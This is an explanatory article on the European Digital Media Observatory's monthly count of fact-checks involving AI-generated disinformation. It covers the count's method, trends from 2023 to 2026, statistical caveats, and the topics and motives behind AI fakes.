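# The European Digital Media Observatory's monthly count of AI-generated disinformation

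## What does EDMO count each month, and how?

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded body that links fact-checkers, researchers and media literacy experts. Each month it publishes a summary of the disinformation that European fact-checkers dealt with the previous month. Disinformation here means content that fact-checkers have shown to be false or misleading. Since March 2023 the summary has included a figure for generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, sound or text, usually from a written request. This figure, the AI share, is the percentage of the network's fact-checking articles that concerned content created or manipulated with AI. It was 5% for March 2023 and 18% for October 2026.

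The AI share measures something narrower than the portion of all disinformation that comes from AI, although EDMO sometimes uses that broader description.

### The hubs and the fact-checking network

According to the European Commission, EDMO started work on 1 June 2020. The Commission chose EDMO's first eight national and regional hubs in 2021. A hub is a consortium that analyses disinformation campaigns and runs media literacy activities in its own country or group of countries. EU programmes fund the hubs, though the Commission describes them as independent of any national or EU authority. In December 2022 the Commission announced six more hubs, with about €8 million in support, which extended coverage to the whole EU. A fifteenth, for Ukraine and Moldova, followed in July 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *New European Digital Media Observatory hub against disinformation in Ukraine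 and Moldova* (2025).

The monthly count comes from members of EDMO's fact-checking network, which is separate from its hubs. To join, EDMO's *Admission Criteria* require a fact-checking organisation to be based in Europe, disclose who owns it, and have published at least 15 fact-checking articles in the three months before it applies. Hub membership is accepted as proof of a European focus but is not required. Some organisations belong to both. TheJournal FactCheck, for example, is one of the three members of EDMO Ireland and also answers the network's monthly questionnaire. Hubs can also run similar counts of their own. In *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026), the Italian hub, IDMO, counted 133 articles from three Italian projects in October 2026 and sorted them by topic.

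### Why AI entered the count in March 2023

The first monthly brief came out in July 2021 and covered June 2021, the first month in EDMO's charts. The network then had 13 members, and the briefs measured only the share of articles about COVID-19. According to EDMO's *From the pandemic to the war in Ukraine* (2023), the editors added the war in Ukraine in February 2022 and climate change that July.

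EDMO next began counting AI-generated disinformation, after two sets of fake images spread widely in March 2023. Millions of people saw pictures of Donald Trump under arrest, and a few days later an image of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket spread worldwide. Zagni and Canetta's *Generative AI marks the beginning of a new era for disinformation* treats that month as the start of a new period for false content, and the brief for March had a similar headline about the dawn of AI-generated mass disinformation. *EDMO Starts Monitoring Disinformation Generated by AI*, a notice from CEDMO, the Central European hub, gives a count of 47 articles out of 1,006, from 23 organisations. It describes the percentage as quite low but adds that the few AI fakes had circulated widely across the EU.

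EDMO began counting in March 2023, when AI images were already in the news, because it expected AI-generated disinformation to grow. The series has no earlier baseline, so it has no data on how often fact-checkers dealt with the manipulated video and synthetic voices that existed before then.

### From questionnaire to percentage

Every month EDMO sends the members of its fact-checking network a questionnaire about the disinformation they detected in the previous month. Tommaso Canetta, who coordinates EDMO's fact-checking work, said in an interview with the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the questionnaire has quantitative and qualitative questions. The network had 55 member organisations at the time. Judging by the published totals, the quantitative questions probably cover how many fact-checking articles each organisation published, how many fell under each monitored topic, and how many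 dealt with AI content. The qualitative answers supply the false stories and recurring messages described in the rest of the document.

Only some members reply in a given month. According to the methodology note in EDMO's *Is the COVID-19 infodemic fading away?* (2023), 23 replied for March 2023 and 30 for April 2023. Two and a half years later, 32 organisations contributed to EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025).

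Editors at Pagella Politica/Facta, an Italian fact-checking organisation, then analyse the answers and write the text. Pagella Politica is also a partner in the consortium behind EDMO and fills in the questionnaire like any other member. EDMO's methodology notes include no step in which the editors review the articles, so the AI label appears to rest on each organisation's own judgement. EDMO publishes the results in the second half of the following month. The April 2023 brief appeared on 17 May, and the September 2026 report appeared on 20 October.

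The formula is a simple ratio:

AI share = (articles about content created or manipulated with AI ÷ all fact-checking articles that the responding organisations published that month) × 100

EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) reports that 35 organisations in the EU and Norway published 1,525 articles in September 2026. Of these, 235 dealt with AI content, or 15.4%, which EDMO rounds to 15%.

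The rounding matters for small changes. Two more AI articles in September would have raised the published figure to 16%. The published figure fell from 5% in March 2023 to 4% in April 2023, but to one decimal place the fall was from 4.7% to 4.1%.

EDMO also pools all the organisations' articles before calculating the share, so an organisation that publishes a lot weighs more than one that publishes little. If one fact-checker publishes 100 articles, 10 of them on AI content, and another publishes 10, 5 of them on AI content, the average of their shares is 30%, but the pooled share is 15 out of 110, or about 14%. The 35 respondents in September averaged 44 articles each, while admission requires only about five a month, so their output could vary widely. In April 2023, for example, EDMO's editors noted that the share for climate change depended mostly on the very high number of articles from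 Spanish organisations, in a month when Spain had a record heatwave. The published method doesn't adjust for a country's population or the size of its fact-checking sector.

The group of responding organisations also changes. Thirty appear in the lists for both June and September 2026. Two, Delfi Lithuania and VerificaRTVE, appear only in June, and five appear only in September, including the German news agency dpa and the Austrian site Mimikama. The AI share was 15% in both months, but the figures come from slightly different groups of organisations.

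### What one article stands for

EDMO counts fact-checking articles, which are published pieces that each test a claim, image or video. A fake that one organisation checks adds one to the count, whether millions of people watched it or a few hundred. A single article may also cover dozens of copies of the same post.

More than one article in the count can cover the same false story. When a fake crosses borders, fact-checkers in several countries write about it, and each article enters the total. If one more AI video had circulated in September and twenty respondents had each published an article on it, the count would have risen to 255 out of 1,545, or 16.5%. EDMO's review of its first 18 briefs lists a claim about secret American bio-laboratories in Ukraine that fact-checkers detected in 22 countries. AFP, the French news agency, publishes fact-checks in many languages, and EDMO's notes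 contain no rule on whether a translated article counts again.

EDMO describes the denominator inconsistently. In the September report, it calls the same 1,525 items "fact-checking articles" in one place and "cases" in another, and labels the chart of topics "total detected disinformation". These terms would be equivalent only if every article exposed something false. Fact-checkers sometimes find that a claim is true, and EDMO has not explained whether respondents leave out such articles. If they include them, the AI share of debunking articles is a little higher than the published figure.

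### A technique among topics

The other percentages in each report are for subjects. In September 2026 EDMO counted 218 articles on immigration (14%), 133 on Ukraine and 130 on health apart from COVID-19 (9% each), and fewer on each of six other subjects, including the EU and climate change. Unlike these subjects, AI is what EDMO's editors call a "manipulation strategy", a way of making false content about any subject.

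One article can therefore count twice. A piece on AI-generated images of Ukrainians being dragged off to the front, which went viral in many countries that September, counts under both Ukraine and AI. A piece on a fake video of the Indonesian volcano Anak Krakatau erupting counts under AI and apparently under none of the nine monitored subjects. The 15% for AI and the 14% for immigration therefore can't be added together, and the higher figure for AI doesn't mean it had become a bigger theme than migration.

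The nine subject counts for September add up to 687 articles, or 45% of the total if no article was counted under two subjects, and less otherwise. More than half of the fact-checkers' articles were therefore about something else. EDMO gives examples of the overlap between AI and the subjects but no figure for it, so a reader cannot work out what fraction of the Ukraine articles, for example, involved AI.

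### No public definition of AI content

EDMO has not published a definition of content "created or manipulated using AI". The methodology notes at the end of the briefs and reports mention the questionnaire but do not reproduce it. They otherwise give only the reference period, the number of respondents and the names of the editors. It is not publicly known whether the questionnaire contains a definition.

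A wholly synthetic photograph is easy to classify, but two organisations could reasonably disagree about how to classify genuine footage with an AI voice-over, an old photograph sharpened with an AI tool, a false article that a chatbot probably wrote, or a claim that a real video is AI-generated. The wording also changed from "AI-generated disinformation" in 2023 to "created or manipulated using AI" in 2026, which is broader if taken literally. It is not known whether respondents changed their practice too. Apart from the definition, the count also depends on what fact-checkers can recognise as AI.

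The examples in the September 2026 report are all pictures or video. This fits a distinction Zagni and Canetta drew when the count began. A false image has to circulate before it can deceive others, so fact-checkers can find it, whereas a chatbot can give a false answer to one person in a private conversation. Because such answers leave nothing public to check, they are almost never counted.

### How EDMO defines a narrative

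The fullest public account of the network's method is a separate statement on the qualitative half of the work. EDMO defines a disinformation narrative there as "a clear message that emerges from a consistent set of contents" that fact-checkers can demonstrate to be false. Its example is the message that Ukrainians are Nazis. If fact-checkers find doctored pictures of President Zelensky wearing swastikas, photographs of Western European neo-Nazis with captions that call them Ukrainians, and film scenes passed off as marches in Kyiv, the network reports that narrative. The report describes the false items and the message they share, and EDMO says explicitly that it implies no estimate of how common far-right opinions are in Ukraine.

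According to the statement, EDMO's network will report a narrative even if it coincides with an opinion people are entitled to hold, provided it finds many demonstrably false items promoting that narrative. For example, EDMO accepts that someone may legitimately think Europe has too many migrants from Muslim-majority countries. The network will still report a narrative to that effect if many items support it with wrong arrival figures, old videos with misleading captions, AI-generated images or similar falsehoods.

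A false narrative can combine AI images with several other kinds of false material. One of the five most widespread false stories of September 2026 consisted of "misleading or AI generated content" about forced conscription in Ukraine. The AI count would include an article about a synthetic video from that story, but not one about a miscaptioned video. The statement contains no counting rules, and EDMO gives no percentages for narratives.

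### From monthly briefs to Monthly Reports

In July 2026, after 60 editions, EDMO replaced the monthly brief with a longer Monthly Report. The first, EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), describes the changes. The questionnaire now goes to more than 70 organisations, and the report covers non-EU countries such as Ukraine, Georgia, Turkey and the states of the Western Balkans. The Slovak think tank GLOBSEC edits a new section on foreign information manipulation and interference, which tracks the actors behind influence campaigns and their techniques, and includes case studies.

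The AI count still covers only the EU and Norway, as the briefs did, although the rest of the report has expanded. The report for June 2026 had 46 respondents, but the AI share, 210 of 1,361 articles, is based on the 32 that work in the EU and Norway. The section on non-EU countries describes narratives and individual stories without percentages. In the same month, AI-generated content that appeared to show Iranian forces shooting down an American helicopter circulated in Turkey. EDMO links to a fact-check by the Turkish organisation Teyit, but that article is not included in the 210 or the 1,361.

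## How has the AI share changed since March 2023?

The AI share has risen from 5% to 18%. Much of the rise came within a few months, and the latest figure is below the peak. The highest known share was in March 2026, when 338 of 1,690 fact-checking articles (20.0%) concerned AI content, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026). EDMO treats January 2026, at 19.9%, as level with March.

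In the table, an asterisk marks a value inferred from what EDMO wrote about another month. A dash marks a month whose number is missing from the table, although EDMO ran the count every month.

| Month | AI articles | All articles | Responding organisations | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 47 | 1,006 | 23 | 4.7% |
| April 2023 | – | – | 30 | 4.1% |
| May 2023 to April 2025 | – | – | – | no higher than about 10%* |
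| May 2025 | – | 1,760 | 33 | no higher than about 10%* |
| June 2025 | – | – | – | about 10%* |
| July 2025 | 152 | 1,483 | 31 | 10.2% |
| August 2025 | 147 | 1,441 | 31 | 10.2% |
| September 2025 | – | – | – | below 12.2%* |
| October 2025 | 210 | 1,722 | 32 | 12.2% |
| November 2025 | 205 | 1,486 | 32 | 13.8% |
| December 2025 | 252 | 1,605 | 38 | 15.7% |
| January 2026 | 325 | 1,633 | 34 | 19.9% |
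| February 2026 | 211 | 1,253 | 32 | 16.8% |
| March 2026 | 338 | 1,690 | 34 | 20.0% |
| April 2026 | 236 | 1,644 | 34 | 14.4% |
| May 2026 | 175 | 1,558 | 32 | 11.2% |
| June 2026 | 210 | 1,361 | 32 | 15.4% |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | above August* |
| August 2026 | – | – | – | below 15.4%* |
| September 2026 | 235 | 1,525 | 35 | 15.4% |
| October 2026 | – | – | – | 18% |

Only the direction of change is known for July and August 2026. EDMO wrote in its September report that the share fell in August and then rose again. The report's chart covers every month up to September and its scale ends at 20%, so July's share was probably no higher than March's.

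### The climb to 20% and the fall to 11%

EDMO's *From Spain to Poland, disinformation on migrants overflows Europe in July* (2025) describes July's 10% as in line with a record set in June. If June's record was about 10%, the share was no higher in any earlier month, including those in the table's long gap. Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war that June. In a list of briefs published by BECID, EDMO's Baltic hub, the June headline describes AI-generated content as leading the false news for the first time. The share stayed at 10% in August, according to EDMO's *Trump's diplomacy and summer weather catalyse disinformation in August* (2025).

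The share took 27 months to double from 5% to about 10%, and seven more to double again. EDMO announced a new record in each of the four months from October 2025 to January 2026. In October, EDMO linked the growth to generative AI software launched that year and expected the share to keep rising. The share rose for three more months, up to the 325 articles reported in EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026).

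The share then fell three percentage points in February, regained them in March, and dropped to 14% in April and 11% in May. The May figure, from EDMO's *Hantavirus disinformation rekindles Covid and vaccines conspiracy theories* (2026), was one percentage point lower than the figure for October 2025, when EDMO forecast further increases.

EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the April drop. April had no crisis or event as big as those of the previous three months, and OpenAI had discontinued Sora, its video-generating app. Both happened at about the same time, so the totals don't show how much each contributed. But the share was back at 15% in June, without Sora. If the closure had an effect, it was either short-lived or small enough for other causes to outweigh it. EDMO attributed the June increase to another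 event, the football World Cup, which set off a trend for AI-generated clips of fans.

Pooling the months by quarter removes some of the noise:

- October to December 2025: 667 of 4,813 articles, or 13.9%
- January to March 2026: 874 of 4,576, or 19.1%
- April to June 2026: 621 of 4,563, or 13.6%

The high AI share in early 2026 looks like a temporary rise above a level of about 14%. Later months were somewhat above that level, with 15% in September and 18% in October. The share also rose year on year, from about 10% in June 2025 to 15% in June 2026, and from 12% in October 2025 to 18% in October 2026. These yearly increases of five or six points are smaller than the ten points the share gained between June 2025 and January 2026.

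### AI articles against all articles

Between March 2023 and September 2026, the number of AI articles grew fivefold, from 47 to 235. The total number of articles grew by only 52%, from 1,006 to 1,525, and so did the number of responding organisations, from 23 to 35. The average was therefore about 44 articles per organisation in both months. AI articles rose from two per organisation to almost seven, while articles about everything else fell from about 42 to 37. The organisations weren't all the same ones, so this doesn't show that any particular newsroom changed its work in that way. But the increase in responding organisations can't by itself explain the increase in AI articles.

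Between July 2025 and September 2026, the number of AI articles rose by 55%, while the total number of articles rose by only 3%. The largest total in the table is the 1,760 articles that EDMO (2025) counted for May 2025.

The total number of fact-checking articles varies a good deal from month to month, though, which changes the AI share even when the number of AI articles stays about the same. EDMO counted 210 AI articles in October 2025, 211 in February 2026 and 210 in June 2026, but the published shares were 12%, 17% and 15%.

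The record share in November 2025 was also due to a fall in the total. EDMO's *Pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation are relying more and more on generative-AI* (2025) reported the record, but the number of AI articles had fallen from 210 to 205 while the total had fallen by 236. With October's total, November's 205 articles would have given a share of 11.9%, slightly below October's. The January and March 2026 peaks are different because both months had far more AI articles than any month in 2025.

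More respondents do not always mean more articles. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) lists 38 responding organisations for December 2025, the most in its table, but they published fewer articles than the 32 that responded in October.

### Which changes are too large for chance?

If EDMO's articles were a random sample from a large pool, the usual 95% margin of error for the share would be

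margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share and n is the number of articles. For September 2026, with p = 0.15 and n = 1,525, the margin is about ±1.8 percentage points. Comparing two months of that size means allowing for chance in both, which widens the margin to about ±2.5 points.

The next table applies this test to each pair of neighbouring months for which both counts are available.

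| Change | Percentage points | Margin from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | +1.6 | ±2.3 |
| November to December 2025 | +1.9 | ±2.5 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | +4.2 | ±2.6 |
| January to February 2026 | −3.1 | ±2.8 |
| February to March 2026 | +3.2 | ±2.8 |
| March to April 2026 | −5.6 | ±2.6 |
| April to May 2026 | −3.1 | ±2.3 |
| May to June 2026 | +4.2 | ±2.5 |

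The rises to the November and December records are each within the margin for a one-month change, but their combined rise of 3.5 points is outside it. The changes in February and March 2026 only just exceed the margin. The October 2026 rise is also borderline. The published 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5%, so the share rose by between 2.1 and 3.1 points from September, and the margin with about 1,500 articles would be about ±2.7 points.

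These margins are probably too narrow, because the articles are not a random sample. Chance affects which fakes spread and which of them fact-checkers pick up, and one fake can lead to several articles. If every fake led to three articles, for example, the 1,525 articles would carry as much information as about 508 independent ones, and all the margins would be about 1.7 times as wide. Of the eight changes in the table, only the fall from March to April 2026 would still stand out.

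The share rose by 10.7 points between March 2023 and September 2026, several times any of these margins, so they don't cast doubt on the long-term rise. But a rise or fall of two or three points in a single month is weak evidence that anything has changed, even when EDMO calls it a record in its headline.

### Who answers the questionnaire

Changes in which organisations respond, as well as chance, add noise to the monthly figures. The February 2026 figure comes from EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026), which lists 32 respondents. Six organisations that answered in January and March are missing from that list: dpa, EFE Verifica, Lakmusz, VRT NWS, Greece Fact Check and Fact Check Cyprus. Two medical fact-checking sites, Medizin transparent and Medicinski potvrđeno, answered in February but not in January or March.

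February's total was 380 articles lower than January's, partly because February has three fewer days. The AI share fell from 20% to 17%, then returned to 20% in March, when the six organisations absent in February came back. AI content may really have dipped in February, but the figures would look much the same if those six organisations check more AI fakes than the average member and medical specialists check fewer. EDMO doesn't publish a count for each organisation, so an outside reader can't tell which explanation is right.

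The AI share among a small group of fact-checkers can differ substantially from the network's. In October 2026, the Italian hub counted 42 articles concerning AI content among the 133 from the three outlets it covers, or 31.6%, compared with EDMO's 18%.

The Italian share has a wide chance margin, about ±8 points, because there are so few articles. Ten fewer AI articles would have lowered it to 26%. The range of roughly 24% to 39% still excludes 18%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Italians may have met more AI fakes that month. The three outlets may also choose different material, since a fact-checker that concentrates on viral pictures and videos will find more AI content than one that mainly checks politicians' statements. One month of data from three outlets isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and 31.6% shouldn't be read as the AI share of disinformation in Italy.

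The Italian numbers also show how much three outlets could affect the European figure. Suppose that EDMO's October total was 1,500 articles, 270 of them on AI content, and that it included all 133 Italian articles, 42 of them on AI content. Without the Italian articles, the share would be 228 of 1,367, or 16.7%, so the published figure would have been 17% instead of 18% even if no fact-checker had changed its work.

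### How one war can move the total

In March 2026, 665 of the 1,690 articles, or 39%, were about the war between Israel and the USA on one side and Iran on the other, which had begun on 28 February. Fact-checkers published only slightly more articles than in January, so articles about the war largely replaced articles on other subjects. This matters for the AI share because some subjects attract more AI content than others.

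A calculation with invented rates shows the effect. Suppose that 30% of war articles concern AI content and 15% of all other articles do, and that neither rate ever changes. In a month without the war the AI share is 15%. With 39% of articles on the war, it becomes

0.39 × 30% + 0.61 × 15% = 20.9%

or about 21%. In April the war's share of articles fell to 11%, and the same rates give 16.7%. The total would have risen by six points and then fallen by four, though AI use had changed neither within war disinformation nor outside it.

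EDMO doesn't publish the AI share of war articles, but 30% is a reasonable guess. If articles on other subjects in March had the same AI share as all articles in May (11.2%), about 115 of them concerned AI content. That leaves 223 of the 665 war articles, or 34%. Using February's share of 16.8% gives about 25%.

So the mix of subjects could account for much of the March peak and the April drop. Cesarini (2026), who chairs EDMO's executive board, wrote in *Old conspiracies and new technologies* of a "sharp rise in AI-generated manipulation" in March alongside the surge in war-related disinformation. The monthly count is consistent with a sharp rise, but also with a shift of attention to a subject in which AI fakes were already common. But the mix can't explain everything. With the invented rates, the share in May, when the war accounted for 3% of articles, would have been about 15%. The actual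 figure was 11%, so either AI content also became less common within some subjects or the 15% rate was too high.

The AI share was almost as high in January 2026, though no single subject dominated. The seven subjects that EDMO monitored that month made up at most a quarter of all articles, and the Greenland crisis, counted separately, made up 3%. AI fakes about Venezuela, protests in Iran and immigration raids in the United States were circulating, but EDMO gave no article counts for those subjects, so the calculation can't be repeated for January.

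A big event doesn't always push the AI share up, either. In August 2026, a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, led to what EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 3 is out* (2026) calls a peak in migration disinformation. Immigration accounted for about 22% of articles that month, judging by the eight-point fall to 14% in September, yet the AI share dropped. Either false content about Ceuta relied on AI less than other disinformation did, or AI content became rarer in other subjects. The AI share rose to 18% in October, when the main subject was again a political crisis with an anti-immigration slant. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 5 is out* (2026) describes that month's focus as disinformation about protests in France.

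## What is the AI-generated content about, and why is it made?

Most of the AI content in EDMO's examples illustrates something already in the news, such as a war, an election, a hurricane or a football tournament. Some of it promotes a political message, and some has little purpose beyond attracting views. EDMO names two main motives, money and polarisation, but it can rarely show which one motivated a particular fake.

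### The first examples, in March 2023

The two fakes that prompted the count came from individuals, not a propaganda operation. According to Zagni and Canetta, a 31-year-old construction worker from the Chicago area posted the image of the Pope in a puffer jacket on Reddit and in a Facebook group for AI art, and did not mean it to become a global sensation. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, tweeted the fake pictures of Trump's arrest without a watermark.

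EU DisinfoLab, which was monitoring fact-checks in France, Germany and Spain, also noticed a fake picture of Vladimir Putin kneeling before Xi Jinping that month. Some creators had made clear that their images weren't real, but copies then circulated without a label, so an image could deceive people even if its maker didn't intend it to. EDMO listed an AI image of the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange in jail among the four most widespread false stories in the EU in April 2023.

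### Wars

AI-generated scenes of the 2026 war between Israel/USA and Iran supported both sides. Some that EDMO described for March exaggerated Iran's successes, showing strikes on Tel Aviv or an Israeli battalion surrendering to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. AI-generated influencers also posed as female Iranian soldiers. Content for the other side mocked Iranian officials by showing them hiding in women's clothes. EDMO's *AI (and Μore) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026) names X, TikTok, Meta's platforms and YouTube as the main places where false content about the war circulated.

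Posts also used AI fakes as "proof" that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, were dead or badly injured. Other posts presented real footage of Netanyahu as AI-generated, which EDMO calls "reverse disinformation". That story was one of the four most widespread that month, though it is a borderline case for the monthly count.

Many of the fakes about Ukraine suggest that its army is giving up or that its people don't want to fight. Canetta told the EESC that AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering circulated in November 2025. Such videos appeared again in February 2026, when EDMO linked to a Greek fact-check of some made with Sora. In March, new TikTok accounts showed fake Ukrainian soldiers complaining that their government had sent 300 troops to the Persian Gulf. September's viral images of forced recruitment had an antisemitic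 counterpart that, according to EDMO, showed two Orthodox Jewish men who escaped the draft.

Disinformation about the February 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, from which Russia was excluded, targeted Ukrainian athletes. It included AI-generated false images and videos of them and AI-generated imitations of trusted European news outlets. Posts claimed that the Ukrainian delegation had to live apart from the other teams and that many of its athletes never went home. EDMO doesn't say which of these claims came with AI content, but it lists anti-Ukrainian disinformation about the Games among the month's four most widespread stories.

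### Migration

AI scenes about migration often attracted attention outside the country they supposedly showed. EDMO cites a fact-check by the German organisation CORRECTIV of a February 2026 video that showed "immigrant schoolchildren" harassing a teacher in France. EDMO's October 2025 examples include an AI video of a French police officer praying in the Paris metro, which the Spanish organisation Maldita.es checked. In June 2026, EDMO cited an image of a Danish school class taking part in a Muslim prayer. The Danish fact-checker TjekDet reported that the image had caused outrage abroad.

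People who live elsewhere may find it harder to tell that such a scene never happened. But CORRECTIV and Maldita.es may just check a lot of foreign material, and a handful of cases isn't enough to settle the question.

In October 2025, an AI-generated picture alluding to attacks on Christmas markets circulated across Europe. By December, images and videos that supposedly showed Muslims attacking the markets were among the most widespread false stories, but it is less clear that these were AI-generated. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise, creating parallel realities* (2026) calls the videos "misleading" and mentions AI only in connection with other content that portrayed Muslim immigrants as hostile to Christmas. All of this content promoted the claim that Muslims threaten Christian traditions while European politicians do nothing.

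In September 2026, fabricated content showed a large crowd of Indians arriving at Zagreb airport in Croatia. EDMO presents it as an example of AI fuelling false news on immigration, but doesn't say which countries it circulated in.

### Politicians and protests

After the US Department of Justice released new documents on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on 30 January 2026, AI images showed political leaders with him. The most viral ones internationally showed Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Similar fakes targeted Chancellor Friedrich Merz in Germany, Taoiseach Micheál Martin in Ireland and the politician Ivan Korčok in Slovakia. The Slovak picture was a digitally altered photograph, according to the fact-checker Demagog.sk, and EDMO doesn't say whether AI was used to alter it.

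In December 2025, a viral AI image showed Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief and a strong critic of Russia, as a member of the Soviet Pioneers, the communist children's organisation. EDMO considers it part of a wider narrative that corrupt hypocrites run the EU. False posts also presented that month's farmers' protests as a "rebellion against the EU", using AI content and old, unrelated footage to exaggerate their size and impact. One AI video, fact-checked in Greece, showed a tractor demolishing a French bank.

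AI-generated content about the French protests of October 2026 carried conflicting messages. IDMO describes images that exaggerated the violence by showing looted shops and Paris in flames. A picture of elderly people being robbed spread widely across Europe after an Israeli account promoted it. Some images ridiculed the students and the cost-of-living protesters, while others supported the protests or showed police officers marching in solidarity.

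### Football fans, disasters and rescued babies

Some of the content has little or no political message. During the 2026 World Cup, AI-generated videos of female fans, often sexualised, became a viral trend. Some of the football content was political, though. One viral video showed a fan dressed as Hitler at a Germany match, and people also used AI to insert racist remarks into match commentary.

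False disaster footage usually concerns a real event. In October 2025, Hurricane Melissa struck and thieves robbed the Louvre, and people used AI to make pictures of what nobody had filmed. Both sets of fakes were among the four most widespread false stories in the EU. In September 2026, people also made AI fakes of real floods in Nepal and Tibet.

Other stories are entirely invented. EDMO's October 2025 examples include a dog saving a child from a falling television and a passer-by catching a child who had fallen from a window. A Facebook page in Malta called "Infinite Facts" gained more than 23,000 followers with similar heartwarming stories, most of them fabricated with AI text and images.

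### What EDMO means by AI slop

Much of this material is what EDMO calls AI slop, AI-generated content that people produce cheaply and in bulk, often to earn money from attention. EDMO's definitions of the term differ. The October 2025 brief defines slop by purpose, as content made to maximise "monetisable engagement". In the EESC interview, Canetta defines it by quality, as "low- to mid-quality content created using AI tools". Cesarini's *Flooding Reality* adds volume, describing slop as a way to flood platforms.

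Calling a video slop doesn't establish that its maker wanted money, because definitions of the word differ on motive. A crude propaganda video is slop by Canetta's definition, but under the October brief's definition it is slop only if someone made it for engagement. Canetta's examples include false videos of Venezuelans celebrating after the United States abducted President Maduro, and the surrendering Ukrainian soldiers. He also mentions deepfakes meant to discredit politicians by making them appear to say things they never said.

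Canetta's worry is about quantity. He says that a deluge of such content during crises and elections "can significantly distort public perception".

### Money, polarisation and organised campaigns

According to the December 2025 brief, AI content is widely shared mainly because it can earn money from engagement on social media and because it is effective at polarising public debate, which benefits "extremist or adversarial forces". The brief adds that organised campaigns, such as Russian war propaganda, also increasingly use AI because it produces convincing fakes quickly and cheaply.

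EDMO's *AI Slop* (2026) calls greed the main driving force behind AI content, even after the mass of propaganda about the Iran war and the Hungarian election. It says this is "quite evident" and cites examples and the work of the journalist Jack Brewster, who describes an industry of coaches, account operators and toolmakers behind the influencers. The examples show that this business exists but not that it accounts for most AI content, and EDMO gives no count of AI articles by motive.

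The topic of a post is a poor guide to why it was made. For example, Geeth Sooriyapura, an influencer in Sri Lanka, set up a network of Facebook pages that published Islamophobic and racist AI posts for British audiences. According to EDMO, he did it to earn money from advertising and traffic. Someone who saw only the posts would probably have thought British extremists made them.

People can also share the same fake for different reasons. Cesarini writes that during the Iran war, opportunists used the same synthetic material as the partisan networks, but purely to make money. X evidently thought money was part of the problem. On 3 March 2026, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that users who posted AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of revenue for 90 days.

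Fraud is another way to make money from AI content, and it doesn't depend on engagement payments. EDMO's October 2025 examples include a deepfake of the British fund manager Anthony Bolton used in an investment scam.

Some of the best evidence of organised campaigns comes from Hungary, which held a parliamentary election in April 2026. AI content there included deepfakes of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, and a picture of a huge crowd supporting the prime minister, Viktor Orbán. The Hungarian fact-checker Lakmusz found paid advertisements containing an AI video of Ursula von der Leyen telephoning Magyar. Whoever placed them was paying to reach voters, so earning money from clicks is an unlikely motive. Lakmusz also identified coordinated networks on TikTok and Facebook that promoted pro-government messages.

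Leaked documents show that John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive and pro-Russian propagandist who works for the Kremlin, used AI to create anti-Western content, according to a November 2026 article on IDMO's website.

The evidence on the French protests is weaker. EDMO's *The greatest threat to European information integrity* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an internal EU assessment of a covert Russian network that had tried to exploit the riots. This makes it plausible that organised actors spread some of the AI images, but doesn't connect the network to any particular image.

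### How sure EDMO is about motive

EDMO's claims about motive are most convincing when someone has identified the people or accounts involved, as with Sooriyapura's pages. For "Infinite Facts", the evidence is the page's history. The page began in 2022, changed its name several times, and grew quickly after switching from generic posts to stories about Malta. EDMO still says only that the main motive "appears to be" engagement farming, collecting likes and followers that the owner can later turn into money.

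In several other cases, EDMO or its Italian hub offers a motive as an inference:

- False content about the Iran war was "likely" driven by ideology as well as by money from clickbait.
- The fake floods in Nepal and Tibet, and the fake volcanic eruption in Indonesia, were "likely" shared to make money.
- An image of the Pink Panther protesting in France, which went viral across Europe, was "probably" also a way to earn money from engagement.

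These guesses are reasonable, since a fake volcano doesn't obviously benefit anyone politically and shocking pictures attract views. But the reports don't cite account earnings or statements from the people who posted the content, so a joke or a wish for attention would explain it just as well.

EDMO also states some motives without hedging. It says people used AI to create "and monetise" the sexualised World Cup videos, and links to a Maldita.es investigation into those videos and pornography. The "probably" in that report applies to a different claim, that the trend caused June's rise in the AI share. EDMO also attributes the TikTok videos about troops in the Persian Gulf to Russian propaganda. The published summary mentions the new accounts and the message, but doesn't explain how analysts traced the videos to Russia.

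### Which topics use AI most?

We can't answer this from EDMO's examples, because its editors choose them. Canetta says the editors include "the most relevant information" from the questionnaire. A vivid fake is more likely to be mentioned than a dull one, and a subject with five examples may have a lower AI share than a subject with one.

The lists of the most widespread stories are also a poor sample. In October 2025, three of the four stories were AI-generated, though only 12% of articles were about AI content. In December, the AI share of articles was higher, at 16%, but none of the four story descriptions mentioned AI.

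Knowing the AI share within each topic would help, but the briefs for October and December 2025 and for February and March 2026 don't report it, and neither do the sections on the EU in the reports for June and September 2026.

The estimate that a quarter to a third of the Iran war articles in March 2026 were about AI-generated content therefore depends on assumed rates for the other subjects. The examples show that the share was above zero, but the published counts alone allow any share up to 51% (338 of 665 articles).

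In the Italian figures for October 2026, 42 articles concerned AI content, while IDMO's nine subjects add up to 36 articles. At least six AI articles must therefore have been about something else, even if every article on those nine subjects involved AI.

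## How much does the count reveal about generative AI's effect on disinformation?

The count is good evidence that AI content has become more common in what European fact-checkers write about. A rising AI share can seem to mean much more than that, so it helps to keep four claims apart:

- People use AI more often to make the falsehoods that fact-checkers check.
- There is more disinformation in total.
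- More people see AI-generated disinformation.
- AI-generated disinformation misleads more people.

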